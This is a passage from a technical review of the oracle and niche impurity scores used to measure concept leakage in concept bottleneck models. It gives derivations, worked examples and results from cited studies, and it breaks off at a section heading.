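| IntCEM | 8.74 → 6.07 | 20.85 → 18.04 | 75.41 → 71.28 | 80.19 → 75.75 |

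The table omits the soft joint CBM. For this model without the penalty and with all concepts, Galliamov and colleagues report an OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43 and a NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31. These are exactly the values Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported in 2023 for their hand-made pure code, which has five synthetic concepts and involves no photographs. The results for AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, also repeat the CUB rows for the autoregressive and probabilistic CBMs without the penalty.

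The remaining rows partly support the scores. The penalty lowers both scores in every row, though it barely changes them for the hard model with independent training. This makes sense because that model's encoder gets no signal from the task, so training does not encourage it to leak. IntCEM has the highest scores, which is also expected because it represents each concept with a vector.

Leakage alone does not easily explain other results in the table. With all concepts, several penalised models have a lower OIS than the hard independent model, which should have had the least leakage. Removing the informative half of the concepts raises the OIS of the hard independent model by 10.5 points and that of the other four models by 10.3 to 12.1 points. The independent encoder has no reason to compensate for missing concepts, so compensation probably doesn't explain most of the rise in the other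 models either. The OIS of the hard independent model also rose, to 12.31, when Galliamov and colleagues removed concepts at random.

It is not entirely clear what the hard rows represent. According to one appendix, hard CBMs pass on values of 0 or 1, but according to another, all the models in the study pass non-binary values to the label predictor. If the hard models were scored on probabilities before rounding, the scores could reflect extra information that the label predictor never received. Even so, the label task would not push an independently trained encoder to add more of this information when concepts are missing.

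Sampling noise also matters for OIS values this small. The standard split of the 5,794 CUB test images leaves about 1,160 for computing the AUCs. If a fifth of them have a given concept, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02, enough to give a pure model an OIS of a few percent. So a fall from 4.31 to 2.56 doesn't mean the penalty removed 40% of the leakage.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Galliamov and colleagues report an OIS of 8.74% for IntCEM on CUB, whereas the four CUB scores in *Learning to Receive Help*, including IntCEM's, range from 21% to 46%. NIS values vary widely too. For models of simple images with two objects, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* reports values between 0.41 and 0.47, below the value for random guessing. Comparisons need to use the same data, code and predictors for every model. *Towards Robust and Reliable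 Concept Representations* (2025) applies the OIS to a new variant of the CEM, but also describes the score as limited as a standalone measure of leakage.

### Agreement with a measure of robustness

*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) compared the OIS with a robustness score based on the similarity between concept vectors rather than on predicting concepts. In a good bird model, for example, the vector for "grey wings" should be close to the vector for "grey tail". The robustness score measures how much each concept's nearest neighbours stay the same after a slight change to the data, with 1 meaning that they do not change.

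One study calculated the oracle impurity score (OIS) and niche impurity score for CEM vectors and for a baseline made from the true concept labels, using coloured handwritten digits, dSprites, CUB and chest x-rays. On most of these datasets, the more robust representation had the lower OIS. The study takes this as a sign that the two scores capture related properties of a representation.

This is weak support for the OIS, because each dataset provides only two data points and one of them is the baseline. The OIS compares representations with the true labels, so a baseline made from those labels should score close to zero regardless of its robustness. On CUB, the robustness scores were 0.97 for the baseline and 0.02 for the CEM, so the two measures were almost certain to agree. On dSprites, the baseline was slightly less robust than the CEM, with a score of 0.19 compared with 0.24. A stronger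 test would compare many trained models on the same dataset, as Parisini and colleagues did with the intervention score.

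## Why a model without leakage can score high

The OIS rises when a model predicts its own concepts badly, and the NIS rises when the true concepts are correlated. Neither is leakage, but either can raise a score more than a real leak does.

### Concept errors and the diagonal

In the earlier example with the concepts "large", "round" and "red", size and roundness predict each other with an AUC of 0.70, and colour is independent of both. Suppose a model outputs the true value of each concept but flips it at random in 15% of images. The flips don't depend on anything in the image, so no unit contains more information about another concept than the true label of its own concept does.

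Each unit now predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.85. The flips also remove 30% of a unit's advantage over guessing, so the AUC between size and roundness falls from 0.70 to 0.64. The difference from the oracle matrix is

$$P - O = \begin{pmatrix} -0.15 & -0.06 & 0 \\ -0.06 & -0.15 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries add up to 0.0747, which gives an OIS of 0.182. The leaking model in the earlier worked example scored only 0.124. The diagonal contributes 0.0675 to the sum, or 90%, and no entry is positive.

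The OIS is working as intended here, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed it to count missing information as well as excess information.

If a model flips each of $k$ concepts with probability $e$, and every true label predicts every other with an AUC of $a$, then

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2e}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{1 + 4(k-1)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}.$$

With independent concepts, the whole score comes from the diagonal, but this isn't true of large sets of correlated concepts. With 112 concepts, an $a$ of 0.65 and 15% errors, the OIS is 0.094, and 91% of its square comes from off-diagonal entries below the oracle's. Leaving out the diagonal would barely change that score, so the signs of the off-diagonal gaps matter too.

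The size of this fall is predictable. Suppose that a unit depends on roundness only through the true size, and that it predicts size with an AUC of $A$. To rank a round object against one that isn't round, the unit helps only if their sizes differ. The round object is the larger one with probability $st$ and the smaller one with probability $(1-s)(1-t)$, where $s$ and $t$ are the true-positive and true-negative rates of the true size label. The difference between these probabilities is $s+t-1$, or $2a-1$, so the unit's AUC for roundness is

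$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(a-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The formula holds for probabilities and vectors as well as for flipped labels. It gives a stricter baseline than the oracle matrix because it predicts the score of an imperfect unit that carries only a noisy version of its own concept. For $A = 0.85$ and $a = 0.70$, it gives the 0.64 found above. An imperfect unit that scored 0.70 would match the oracle, but some of its information about roundness would have to come from something other than its own concept.

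### Splitting the score on lung-nodule models

Sadia Parveen and Tehseen Zia separate these effects in *Certified, Not Explained*. They report the mean of the purity matrix's diagonal, which measures how well each representation predicts its own concept, and two measures of cross-concept information. The first, EXCESS, is the mean off-diagonal entry of the purity matrix minus that of the oracle matrix. The second, NEX, allows for a weak diagonal:

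$$\text{NEX} = \frac{\overline{P}_{\text{off}} - 0.5}{\overline{P}_{\text{diag}} - 0.5} - \frac{\overline{O}_{\text{off}} - 0.5}{\overline{O}_{\text{diag}} - 0.5}.$$

A bar denotes a mean. Both measures rank the two three-concept models correctly:

| Model | OIS | Mean diagonal | EXCESS | NEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks, few errors | 0.124 | 0.98 | +0.048 | +0.106 |
| No leakage, 15% errors | 0.182 | 0.85 | −0.020 | 0.000 |

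The NEX of the second model is exactly zero because random flips shrink the diagonal and off-diagonal advantages by the same factor.

Parveen and Zia applied these measures to CBMs that predict whether a lung nodule is malignant from one slice of a CT scan. Radiologists had rated six concepts, including lobulation and texture, for each of 764 nodules from 348 patients. Parveen and Zia trained each type of model with three seeds on each of five folds and computed the matrices on the held-out nodules. Their predictors had 32 hidden units, as in the original procedure.

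The table shows four of their five models. "Separate channels" means each concept has its own 64 of the network's 384 channels, while "shared" means every concept uses all 384. The gates block out parts of the image. The final model has separate channels and gates, and its training also used outlines of the nodules for half the patients.

| Model | OIS | Mean diagonal | EXCESS | NEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
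| Separate channels, gates | 0.349 | 0.677 | −0.030 | 0.490 |
| Shared channels, gates | 0.347 | 0.686 | −0.006 | 0.575 |
| Separate channels, no gates | 0.335 | 0.708 | +0.006 | 0.535 |
| Final model | 0.344 | 0.694 | +0.005 | 0.597 |

The low diagonals explain why all the scores are so high. In the final model, the representations' AUCs for their own concepts average 0.306 below a perfect score. Even if all the off-diagonal entries matched exactly, six gaps of that size would give an OIS of 0.25. These gaps account for the diagonal's 54% to 60% share of the squared OIS.

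Giving each concept separate channels lowered EXCESS by 0.024 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.037), with the same sign in all five folds. Compressing the shared features to 64 dimensions did not remove the effect, so the larger input did not cause it. The OIS barely changed (0.349 against 0.347), partly because the model with shared channels was already slightly below the oracle level. Moving further below that level increases the distance that the OIS measures, even though the representations hold less information about other concepts.

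The gates show a different problem. They lowered EXCESS by 0.036 but also lowered the diagonal by 0.031, and the OIS rose from 0.335 to 0.349. Parveen and Zia say that the OIS ranked the two models in the wrong order. That is true if the score is meant to measure cross-concept information, but the gated model is further from the oracle. This evidence is weaker than the channel comparison, because NEX fell in only three of five folds and the OIS difference of 0.014 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.021 for one model and 0.030 for the other).

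Parveen and Zia specified in advance that the final model should have an EXCESS below zero. The model failed this test, with an EXCESS of +0.005 (confidence interval −0.012 to +0.021). They conclude that the model does not leak beyond what the correlations between the true concepts imply.

Their averages leave that conclusion uncertain. If the diagonal accounts for at most 60% of the final model's squared OIS, the off-diagonal gaps have a typical size of at least 0.12. Gaps that large can average 0.005 only if positive and negative ones cancel. Some of their size is noise, since each held-out fold has only about 150 nodules and a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.05. The rest could include real leaks between some pairs of concepts, offset by lost information between others.

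The NEX of 0.597 also needs an explanation. In this dataset, one concept's true label predicts another concept with a mean AUC of 0.680. If a representation held only a noisy version of its own concept and had a diagonal AUC of 0.694, it would predict the other concepts with an AUC of about 0.57. The measured mean is 0.685, so the representations predict other concepts almost as well as their own. They may all encode the same general impression of the nodule rather than the concepts they are named after, and they would still pass a test based on EXCESS.

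The predictors use the 64 or 384 features behind each concept, whereas the model's label predictor receives only six probabilities. The results therefore describe information inside the network, some of which may never reach the malignancy prediction. They also come from a single dataset, and all 15 runs use the same five folds. The share of 54% to 60% may not hold for other datasets, although the arithmetic of the diagonal does.

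### Correlated concepts raise the NIS

The NIS has no oracle baseline, so correlated concepts raise it even without leakage. Galliamov and colleagues nevertheless write that the OIS and NIS together evaluate concepts without unrealistic assumptions about independence.

The hand-made pure code shows by how much. Its five concepts come from normal variables with a correlation of 0.25. After the variables have been turned into yes-or-no concepts, their correlation is

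$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.25) = 0.161.$$

Below a threshold of 0.161, every niche contains every unit, so the complement is empty and the AUC is 0.5. Above it, each niche contains only the concept's own unit, and the classifier predicts that concept from the other four units.

To find the best possible AUC for this prediction, write each normal variable as $0.5\,W + \sqrt{0.75}\,E_j$, where $W$ is common to all five concepts and $E_j$ belongs to one. If $W$ has the value $w$, each concept is present with probability $p = \Phi(w/\sqrt{3})$, independently of the others. The concepts are interchangeable, so the classifier only needs to know how many of the other four are present. If the fifth concept is present, the probability that $m$ of the others are too is

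$$2\binom{4}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^{\,m+1}(1-p)^{4-m}\big],$$

where the expectation is over $W$. The results are:

| Other concepts present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth concept present | 7.2% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Fifth concept absent | 18.1% | 28.7% | 27.6% | 18.4% | 7.2% |

Draw one example from each row. The example with the fifth concept has more of the other concepts 54% of the time, and the two tie 21% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.648. On the usual grid of thresholds, the score is

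$$\text{NIS} = 0.05\,\big[\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5+1) + 3 \times 0.5 + 16 \times 0.648\big] \approx 0.63.$$

The measured value was 0.66, which is 0.16 above the supposed ideal of 0.5. A perfect classifier without any leakage would account for 0.13 of that excess.

The problem is probably much worse for the bird data. All birds of a species have the same 112 labels, because Koh and colleagues assigned them by majority vote. Unless two species differ in exactly one attribute, any 111 of the true labels determine the remaining one. So once the threshold is high enough to leave most attributes outside the niche, an ideal classifier would reach an AUC of nearly 1 on a model with perfect, leak-free concepts. Such a model would probably score well above the 0.65 that Galliamov and colleagues measured for their hard, independently trained CBM.

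Concept errors can raise the NIS as well. With independent concepts that are each present in half of the examples, a unit that flips its label with probability $e$ has a correlation of $1-2e$ with the true concept. At higher thresholds, the unit drops out of its own niche and predicts its concept from outside with an AUC of $1-e$. The exact integral is

$$\text{NIS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2e) + 2e(1-e) = \tfrac{1}{2} + e - 2e^2.$$

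For an error rate of 15%, this is 0.605, close to the 0.62 of the leaking model in the worked example for the NIS.

### Subtracting an oracle NIS

The NIS can be given the baseline it lacks by computing it a second time from the true labels. The following version also deals with units that drop out of their own niches:

1. Compute the niches from the correlations between the true concepts, and use these niches for both scores.
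2. For each concept and threshold, train a classifier on the true labels outside the niche. Call its test AUC $\text{NI}^{\text{oracle}}_j(\beta)$.
3. Train another classifier of the same kind on the model's representations of the same concepts, with the same data split, to obtain $\text{NI}_j(\beta)$.
4. Subtract the two values, then average over the concepts and integrate over the thresholds:

$$\Delta\text{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[\text{NI}_j(\beta) - \text{NI}^{\text{oracle}}_j(\beta)\big]\,d\beta.$$

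With ideal classifiers, the pure code now scores 0 and the impure code 0.28. The model that flips independent concepts scores almost exactly 0. The leaking model in the worked example scores 0.13. Its leak now counts at the lowest thresholds too, because the hidden copy no longer puts the second representation in the first concept's niche. For accurate models, the artefact at a threshold of 1 also cancels.

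The classifiers need retraining for each niche because a single masked classifier may never learn the relationships between the true concepts. In that case, the oracle NIS would be close to 0.5, and subtracting it would remove none of the effect of correlation.

Like EXCESS, this difference can be negative if the model makes errors, and losses for some concepts can hide leaks for others. The table of differences by concept and threshold avoids most of that cancellation. But subtraction doesn't help when the oracle AUC is close to 1, as is likely for the bird data. The remaining representations can then barely predict a concept better than the true labels do, so even a severe leak would add very little.

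### Should a hard CBM score zero?

Parisini and colleagues treat the clearly positive OIS of their hard CBMs as evidence against the score, because they hold that these models cannot leak. Three effects, including leakage, can produce such a value.

The simplest reason is sampling noise. A hard model that predicts every concept correctly has an OIS of 0 if both matrices use the same split and the same predictor training. With separate splits and 200 test examples, the noise formula gives an OIS of about 0.08 for three concepts.

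Concept errors add to this, as in the flipping example. They are probably a minor factor in the synthetic datasets of Parisini and colleagues, where the soft and logit models in the matched pairs had concept accuracy above 99%. A 1% error rate adds only about 0.01 to the OIS of three independent concepts. If their hard models were similarly accurate, noise is the likelier explanation.

Third, binary predictions can be more strongly related to each other than the true concepts are. Suppose the encoder cannot determine an object's size in 30% of images, perhaps because nothing else in the picture gives the scale. Large objects are more often round, so in those images it outputs "large" for round objects and "small" for the rest. This guess is right 70% of the time, so training on concept labels alone rewards it.

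If half of the objects are large and half are round, the "large" unit is right in 91% of all images. It also matches roundness in $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 = 79\%$ of them, while the true size matches roundness in 70%. The unit therefore carries 0.26 bits of information about roundness, compared with 0.12 for the true label. This extra information is inter-concept leakage by the definition used so far, and a single binary value is enough to carry it.

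The table gives the OIS that each effect would produce on its own in the three-concept example.

| Hard model | Diagonal gaps | Off-diagonal gaps | OIS | Leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions, same split | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Perfect predictions, separate splits of 200 | 0 | Random, both signs | About 0.08 | No |
| 15% random errors | −0.15 | 0 or −0.06 | 0.18 | No |
| Size guessed from roundness in 30% of images | −0.09 for "large" | +0.09 for one pair | 0.08 | Yes |

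The second and fourth models have nearly the same OIS. Repeating the calculation on new splits distinguishes them, because the random gaps change sign but the +0.09 gap remains.

Whether the fourth model counts as leaking depends on the definition. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the term only for information about the task label that the concept labels do not contain. By that definition the model would not leak, because a guess based on roundness adds nothing to the full set of true labels, which already includes roundness. The guess is also harmless for interventions if the label predictor was trained on true concepts, because it never learned to treat "large" as a sign of roundness. It still misleads a person who reads "large" as a separate observation, when in some images it only repeats the shape.

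Parisini and colleagues report low scores on hard models for their own measures, the CTL and ICL. Both measures ignore lost information, so random errors don't raise them. But the ICL for size and roundness would be 0.14 in the guessing model, so the near-zero ICL values they report suggest that the hard models they tested did little guessing of this kind.

Even a hard CBM should be expected to have a NIS above 0.5. On the TabularToy dataset, which has three concepts, a hard CBM with perfect predictions would have a NIS of 0.60 at a latent correlation of 0.25 and 0.66 at a correlation of 0.75, assuming ideal classifiers. Parisini and colleagues plot the NIS on an axis rescaled so that 0 means no leakage and 1 means the maximum, which would put these two models at 0.21 and 0.32. They also found high values on datasets with independent concepts, where an accurate hard model should score about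 0.51. Correlation does not explain those values, but something in the implementation may have contributed.

It also matters whether the scores use values from before or after rounding because, as Almudévar and colleagues point out, training a hard CBM does not constrain the representation behind the rounded values. Parisini and colleagues' plot of one hard CBM's activations has a peak near 0.5, so at least that plot uses values from before rounding. A test of whether a hard bottleneck leaks should give the predictors the same zeros and ones that the label predictor receives.

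## Why a model with usable leakage can score low

A low score does not rule out leakage. The predictors may be too weak to read a fine code, as with the hand-made one, and even perfect predictors miss information that the scores don't test for. The examples below assume perfect predictors and, unless stated otherwise, independent concepts that are each present in half the images.

### Information about something without a label

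Suppose a model describes objects as large, round and red, and its task is to tell striped objects from plain ones. Stripes are unrelated to the three concepts, and nobody has labelled them. The "red" unit outputs 0.97 for a plain red object and 0.99 for a striped one. For objects that aren't red, it outputs 0.01 or 0.03. The label predictor can then solve the task perfectly, while the true concepts would allow only 50% accuracy. The purity and oracle matrices are identical, so the OIS is 0, and the NIS is 0.5125, the same as for any clean model on the 21-point grid. But the CTL of the "red" unit is 1, the highest possible value.

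The task could instead be to find objects that are both large and striped. One model encodes the stripes in its "red" unit, and its label predictor combines them with the "large" unit. A second model encodes the answer itself in its "red" unit. Every object that is both large and striped is large, so the answer predicts "large" with an AUC of 0.75, and the second model's OIS is 0.17. The first model's OIS is still 0. Both models solve the task perfectly, though the true concepts would allow only 75% accuracy. The OIS depends on how much the leaked information overlaps with an annotated concept, not on how much it helps the label predictor.

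Incomplete concept sets encourage the kind of leakage that the scores miss. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the information missing from such a set as $I(Y;X \mid C)$, which is what the image reveals about the label beyond what the true concepts reveal. A model has to pass on this information to be fully accurate, and none of it needs to be related to any single concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* counts only this information as leakage. By that definition, a model can leak heavily and still have a perfect OIS.

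Shortening the concept list can both increase leakage and remove the evidence of it. In an informal test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the units predicted an independent concept that was missing from the bottleneck with an AUC of about 0.75. An OIS for the remaining concepts would not measure this leakage, because it has no column for the missing concept. In the same group's handwritten-digit experiment, the concept values leaked, but neither score can be computed because both concepts were always absent, which leaves every AUC undefined.

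### A message split between two units

The OIS tests one unit at a time, so it misses information that two units carry jointly, as in the bird model with bright backgrounds. The table shows the same kind of code in the model of objects, where the colour is encoded as the exclusive or of two small marks, which is true when exactly one of them is on.

| Background | Object | Mark in the "large" unit | Mark in the "round" unit |
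|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Not red | Off | Off |
| Dark | Red | Off | On |
| Bright | Not red | On | On |
| Bright | Red | On | Off |

Each mark is on for half of the red objects and half of the others, so the OIS is 0. The ICL is also 0, because any two of the three units are independent.

As in the bird model, the NIS can detect this leak. It is about 0.67 if the classifier has learned to combine the two units. With $k$ concepts, the score exceeds 0.5 by only $0.5/k$, which is 0.004 for 112 concepts. A model could also spread the colour over $m$ marks so that any $m-1$ of them give no information about it. As $m$ grows, small networks have more trouble learning such a rule from a limited number of examples.

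The split message can interfere with interventions. If a user confirms that an object is large, the unit's value changes to 1, which the label predictor treats as a mark. For objects on a dark background, this reverses the colour that the two marks encode.

The example shows that a model can leak completely and still have an OIS of 0, but such an exact split is probably uncommon. There is no obvious reason for training to produce one, especially when the "red" unit already supplies the colour. In practice, leakage seems more likely to come from many weak hints spread over many units, as in the earlier example about beak shape.

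### A strong linear leak that the NIS leaves out

The NIS removes every representation that is visibly related to a concept before it tests the rest. If a leak is strong and linear, this step removes the leaking representation.

Take two concepts, each represented by a vector of two numbers. The first number is the true value of the vector's own concept. The second is a spare number that agrees with the other concept in a proportion $a$ of the images. At $a = 0.5$ the spare number is noise, and at $a = 1$ it is an exact copy. The NIS for concept 1 follows in three steps:

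1. The spare number in representation 2 has a correlation of $2a-1$ with concept 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use the largest correlation of any coordinate for the whole vector, so this is also the correlation of representation 2.
2. At thresholds below $2a-1$, both representations are in the niche of concept 1. Nothing remains outside it, and the AUC is 0.5.
3. At thresholds from $2a-1$ up to 1, only representation 1 is in the niche. The classifier receives representation 2 and reads concept 1 from the spare number, with an AUC of $a$.

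Concept 2 gives the same result, so the exact integral is

$$\text{NIS} = (2a-1)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + (2-2a)\cdot a = 3a - 2a^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For the OIS, the two off-diagonal gaps are $a - 0.5$ each, and the score is $\sqrt{2}\,(a - 0.5)$.

| Agreement with the other concept | NIS | OIS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.580 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.580 | 0.57 |
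| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.71 |

The NIS rises until the agreement reaches 75% and then falls, so a weak leak with 60% agreement gets the same score as a strong one with 90%, and a complete copy gets the same score as a clean model. Galliamov and colleagues interpret a NIS of 0.5 as an absence of impurity, but in this example it can also mean that each vector fully contains both concepts. The OIS rises steadily with the agreement, up to its maximum for two concepts.

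The result at $a = 1$ depends on the score given to an empty complement. If both complements are empty, the outputs of niche_impurity in Kazhdan's library stay constant even after the softmax, and the AUC is 0.5. The code therefore agrees with the derivation, as long as the user moves whole vectors in and out of the niche. With 21 thresholds, both $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1$ give 0.5125.

This agreement breaks down if only one representation leaks. Suppose representation 2 contains a copy of concept 1, but representation 1 contains nothing about concept 2. The complement of concept 1's niche is empty, so the output for concept 1 should be constant. The complement of concept 2's niche is representation 1. If the classifier's output for concept 2 varies even slightly with this input, the softmax transfers the variation to the output for concept 1. That output then follows concept 1 exactly, either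 directly or inversely, so its AUC is 1 or 0 instead of 0.5. Computing the AUCs from the raw outputs prevents this.

The problem is limited when each unit outputs a single number, because the unit's own concept must still dominate that number. Suppose that each of two units outputs the value of its own concept plus $m$ times the value of the other, with $m$ between 0 and 1. Its correlation with the other concept is $m/\sqrt{1+m^2}$, which stays below 0.71. The NIS is nearly 1 when $m$ is tiny but positive, and falls to about 0.65 as $m$ approaches 1. The score therefore falls when it should rise, as the leak becomes more visible, but it doesn't return to 0.5. Models with vector representations, such as CEMs, are more at risk of scoring low despite usable leakage.

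The oracle-corrected NIS solves the problem by defining the niches by the correlations between the true concepts. Representation 2 then stays outside the niche of concept 1 however much it leaks, and the corrected score is $a - 0.5$.

### One leak among 112 concepts

A complete leak from one unit about one other concept produces a single gap of at most 0.5 in the difference matrix. If $n$ entries have this gap and all others are zero, the OIS is

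$$\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{n \cdot 0.5^2} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}.$$

For one leak among 112 concepts, this is 0.009. If the two concepts are related and the true label already reaches an AUC of 0.65, it falls to 0.006. The table compares one complete leak with the noise in a test fold of 200 examples, where each AUC has an error of about 0.04.

| Concepts | One complete leak, no noise | Noise, no leak | Both |
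|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.065 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.212 |
| 112 | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

The leak dominates the score when there are three or five concepts, but changes only the fourth decimal place when there are 112. The model would need about 80 complete leaks for them to contribute as much as the noise. Even the hand-made pure code of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, which has five concepts and no leaks, scored 0.047, about five times the score of one complete leak among 112 concepts.

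The harm a leak does to interventions on its unit doesn't shrink in the same way. A model with 112 concepts also has 12,432 places where such a leak could occur, and an average over all of them is a poor measure of the few that matter for a particular intervention.

The difference matrix shows individual gaps that the average hides, but noise can still obscure small ones. Among 12,432 gaps, each with an error of 0.04, the largest will be around 0.16 by chance alone, so a gap of 0.35 or 0.5 stands out clearly but a gap of 0.1 does not.

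### Scores computed on the wrong values

The scores describe only the values that the evaluator stores. In a CEM, the label predictor receives the vectors, but the concept probability is an obvious value to store because it is a single number that users can see.

Suppose a CEM gives every black-winged bird a probability of exactly 1 for "wing is black" and every other bird 0. The model computes new "present" and "absent" vectors for each photograph, so one coordinate in both wing vectors can be 1 for a curved beak and 0 for a straight one. If the beak vectors contain the wing colour in the same way, the OIS for these two concepts is 0 when computed from the probabilities and 0.71 from the vectors.

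This mistake is most misleading when someone compares models with different concept weights. The paper that proposed the CTL and ICL found that stronger concept supervision moves leaked information from a CEM's probabilities into its vectors, and that CEMs leak heavily whatever their hyperparameters. A score computed from the probabilities would fall as the supervision increased, and the evaluator might conclude that the leakage had gone.

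The concept loss may explain why the information moves. If a model encodes a straight beak by lowering a correct probability from 0.99 to 0.97, the loss for that concept rises from 0.010 to 0.030. A larger concept weight increases this penalty. The loss depends on the vectors only through the probability, so encoding the beak shape in a coordinate that doesn't affect the probability doesn't increase the loss.

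As Espinosa Zarlenga explains, information leaked into a CEM's vectors also survives interventions, because a correction replaces one input-dependent vector with another. That may be why CEMs trained on only 22 of the bird concepts responded to corrections at least about as well as an independently trained CBM. This leakage may do little harm to interventions, but scoring the probabilities cannot reveal it. Scoring the vectors with the NIS isn't a safe alternative either, since a clear copy in one coordinate is enough to put the whole vector in the niche.

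A bypass creates a similar gap. A hybrid CBM passes extra units to the label predictor along with the concept values, and these units have no concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga trained one with 22 bird concepts and 500 extra units and compared it with an independently trained CBM:

| Model | Mean AUC for the concepts | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, 22 units | 0.939 | 47.6% |
| Hybrid CBM, 22 + 500 units | 0.937 | 73.3% |

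The concept units are about equally accurate, so most of the extra 26 points of task accuracy probably come through the bypass. The purity matrix has no rows for the 500 extra units, so an OIS for the 22 concept units would be the same whatever those 500 contained.

Such an OIS also could not show how much the label predictor relies on the bypass. The hybrid model in the table had an extra loss term that penalised task errors when all the concepts were set to their true values. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest label-predictor weights belonged to the same concepts as in the independent CBM. Two independent CBMs with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid model without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM. The two hybrid models use their concepts very differently, even though they have the same kinds of units.

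Kazhdan's library includes a class for models with a bypass, BypassJointCBM, which returns the task predictions, concept values and extra activations as three separate outputs. Its label predictor receives the concept values and extra activations joined together, but an evaluator can easily pass only the concept values to purity.py and leave out the bypass. The niche-finding function accepts more columns than there are concepts, so a NIS can include the extra units. It will still miss units that copy a concept too clearly and any information unrelated to the concepts.

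### Units that depend on the wrong part of the image

A unit can also give the right answer on every ordinary image while depending on pixels that have nothing to do with its concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tested this with simple synthetic images. In the two-object version, each image has one shape on the left and one on the right, and each shape is either a triangle or a square. Each side has two concepts, "is square" and "is triangle". The two shapes are independent, so the models have no shortcut to learn. The training set had 256 images.

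The study trained encoders with three to seven layers, all of which reached perfect concept and task accuracy. It then kept the pixels of one object fixed and searched for changes to the rest of the image that would move that object's concept prediction as far as possible. The average movement is the locality leakage:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\max_{x'}\;\big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|,$$

where $x'$ must match the original image $x$ in the region that determines concept $j$. A value of 0 means that nothing outside the region affects the prediction, and 1 means that such changes can reverse it completely.

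Locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every model and exceeded 0.9 for the seven-layer models. On the two-object images, it differed widely between three and seven layers. The OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth, about what noise alone would produce with 200 test examples. The NIS stayed between 0.41 and 0.47, so it didn't reveal the leakage either. Its values below 0.5 probably come from the implementation and don't indicate unusual purity.

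Depth seems to matter more than size in these convolutional networks. Seven-layer models still had a locality leakage of 1.0 when the study held the number of parameters or the receptive field constant. In fully connected networks, by contrast, deeper models often had lower locality leakage.

The scores miss this leakage because they use ordinary test images. Suppose the unit for "left is square" is correct for all four combinations of shapes, but an unusual pattern on the right can reverse its output. No test image contains that pattern, so the unit's outputs match the true labels and the OIS is 0.

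On ordinary images, the unit contains no more information about the right-hand object than the true label does, so this isn't leakage under the earlier definition. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* also distinguishes leakage, which concerns what concept predictions encode, from locality, which concerns how those predictions react to irrelevant changes. In its experiment, connections that bypass the bottleneck, a proposed remedy for leakage, left locality leakage near 1 in five-layer and seven-layer models. Espinosa Zarlenga still cites the paper alongside studies of leakage, as evidence that accurate concepts don't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

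A high locality leakage doesn't show that a model normally uses the wrong object, because the search can choose pixel values that never occur in the data, and neural networks are often sensitive to such changes. With a penalty for large changes, the search still produced slightly altered images with leakage near 1, but these were also the result of a deliberate search. Covering one object with black pixels is a less extreme test. The table shows the average change in the concept predictions when this is done to the synthetic images. The probabilistic CBM in the table represents each concept by a normally distributed vector.

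| Model | Locality leakage | Change after covering the concept's own object | Change after covering another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer CBM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| CEM | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

The seven-layer CBM has the worst locality leakage but depends mostly on the correct object when objects are covered with a simple black patch. The CEM and the probabilistic CBM have lower locality leakage, yet covering the wrong object affects them almost as much as covering the right one. Locality leakage alone is therefore a poor guide to which pixels a model uses.

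The bird models give better evidence that some units use the wrong region. Covering the relevant body part changed the concept predictions of a seven-layer CBM by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed them by 0.107. The study suggests that the models infer the colour of the tail from the head and body. This works on ordinary photographs because the parts of a bird, unlike the shapes, are strongly related.

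A theorem in the same paper describes when it works. Suppose that $s$ clues from other concepts each indicate the value of a concept with an error of at most $\alpha$, and that each clue is present with a probability of at least $\beta$. A predictor that never looks at the concept's own region can then have an error of no more than

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten clues, an $\alpha$ of 0.02 and a $\beta$ of 0.3, the bound is about 5%. The proof multiplies the probabilities that the individual clues are absent, which requires the clues to be independent. Bird attributes are not independent, so the bound is only a rough guide for them.

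This second case can be leakage in the ordinary sense. Suppose that half of all birds have black wings, half have black tails, and the two colours agree in 98% of birds. If the "tail is black" unit outputs the wing colour, it predicts the wing with an AUC of 1, compared with 0.98 for the true tail label. The excess is real but small, and the unit also predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.98. The OIS for these two concepts is 0.028, low enough to be mistaken for noise, although the unit never uses the tail.

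The scores can reveal that a model is using the wrong part of an image if the cue there separates the concepts in a way that the true labels do not. This may have happened in the background-colour experiment. The scores become less sensitive as the concepts become more closely related, but datasets with closely related concepts also give a model the most opportunity to use one part of an image in place of another.

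## What to run beside the scores and how to report them

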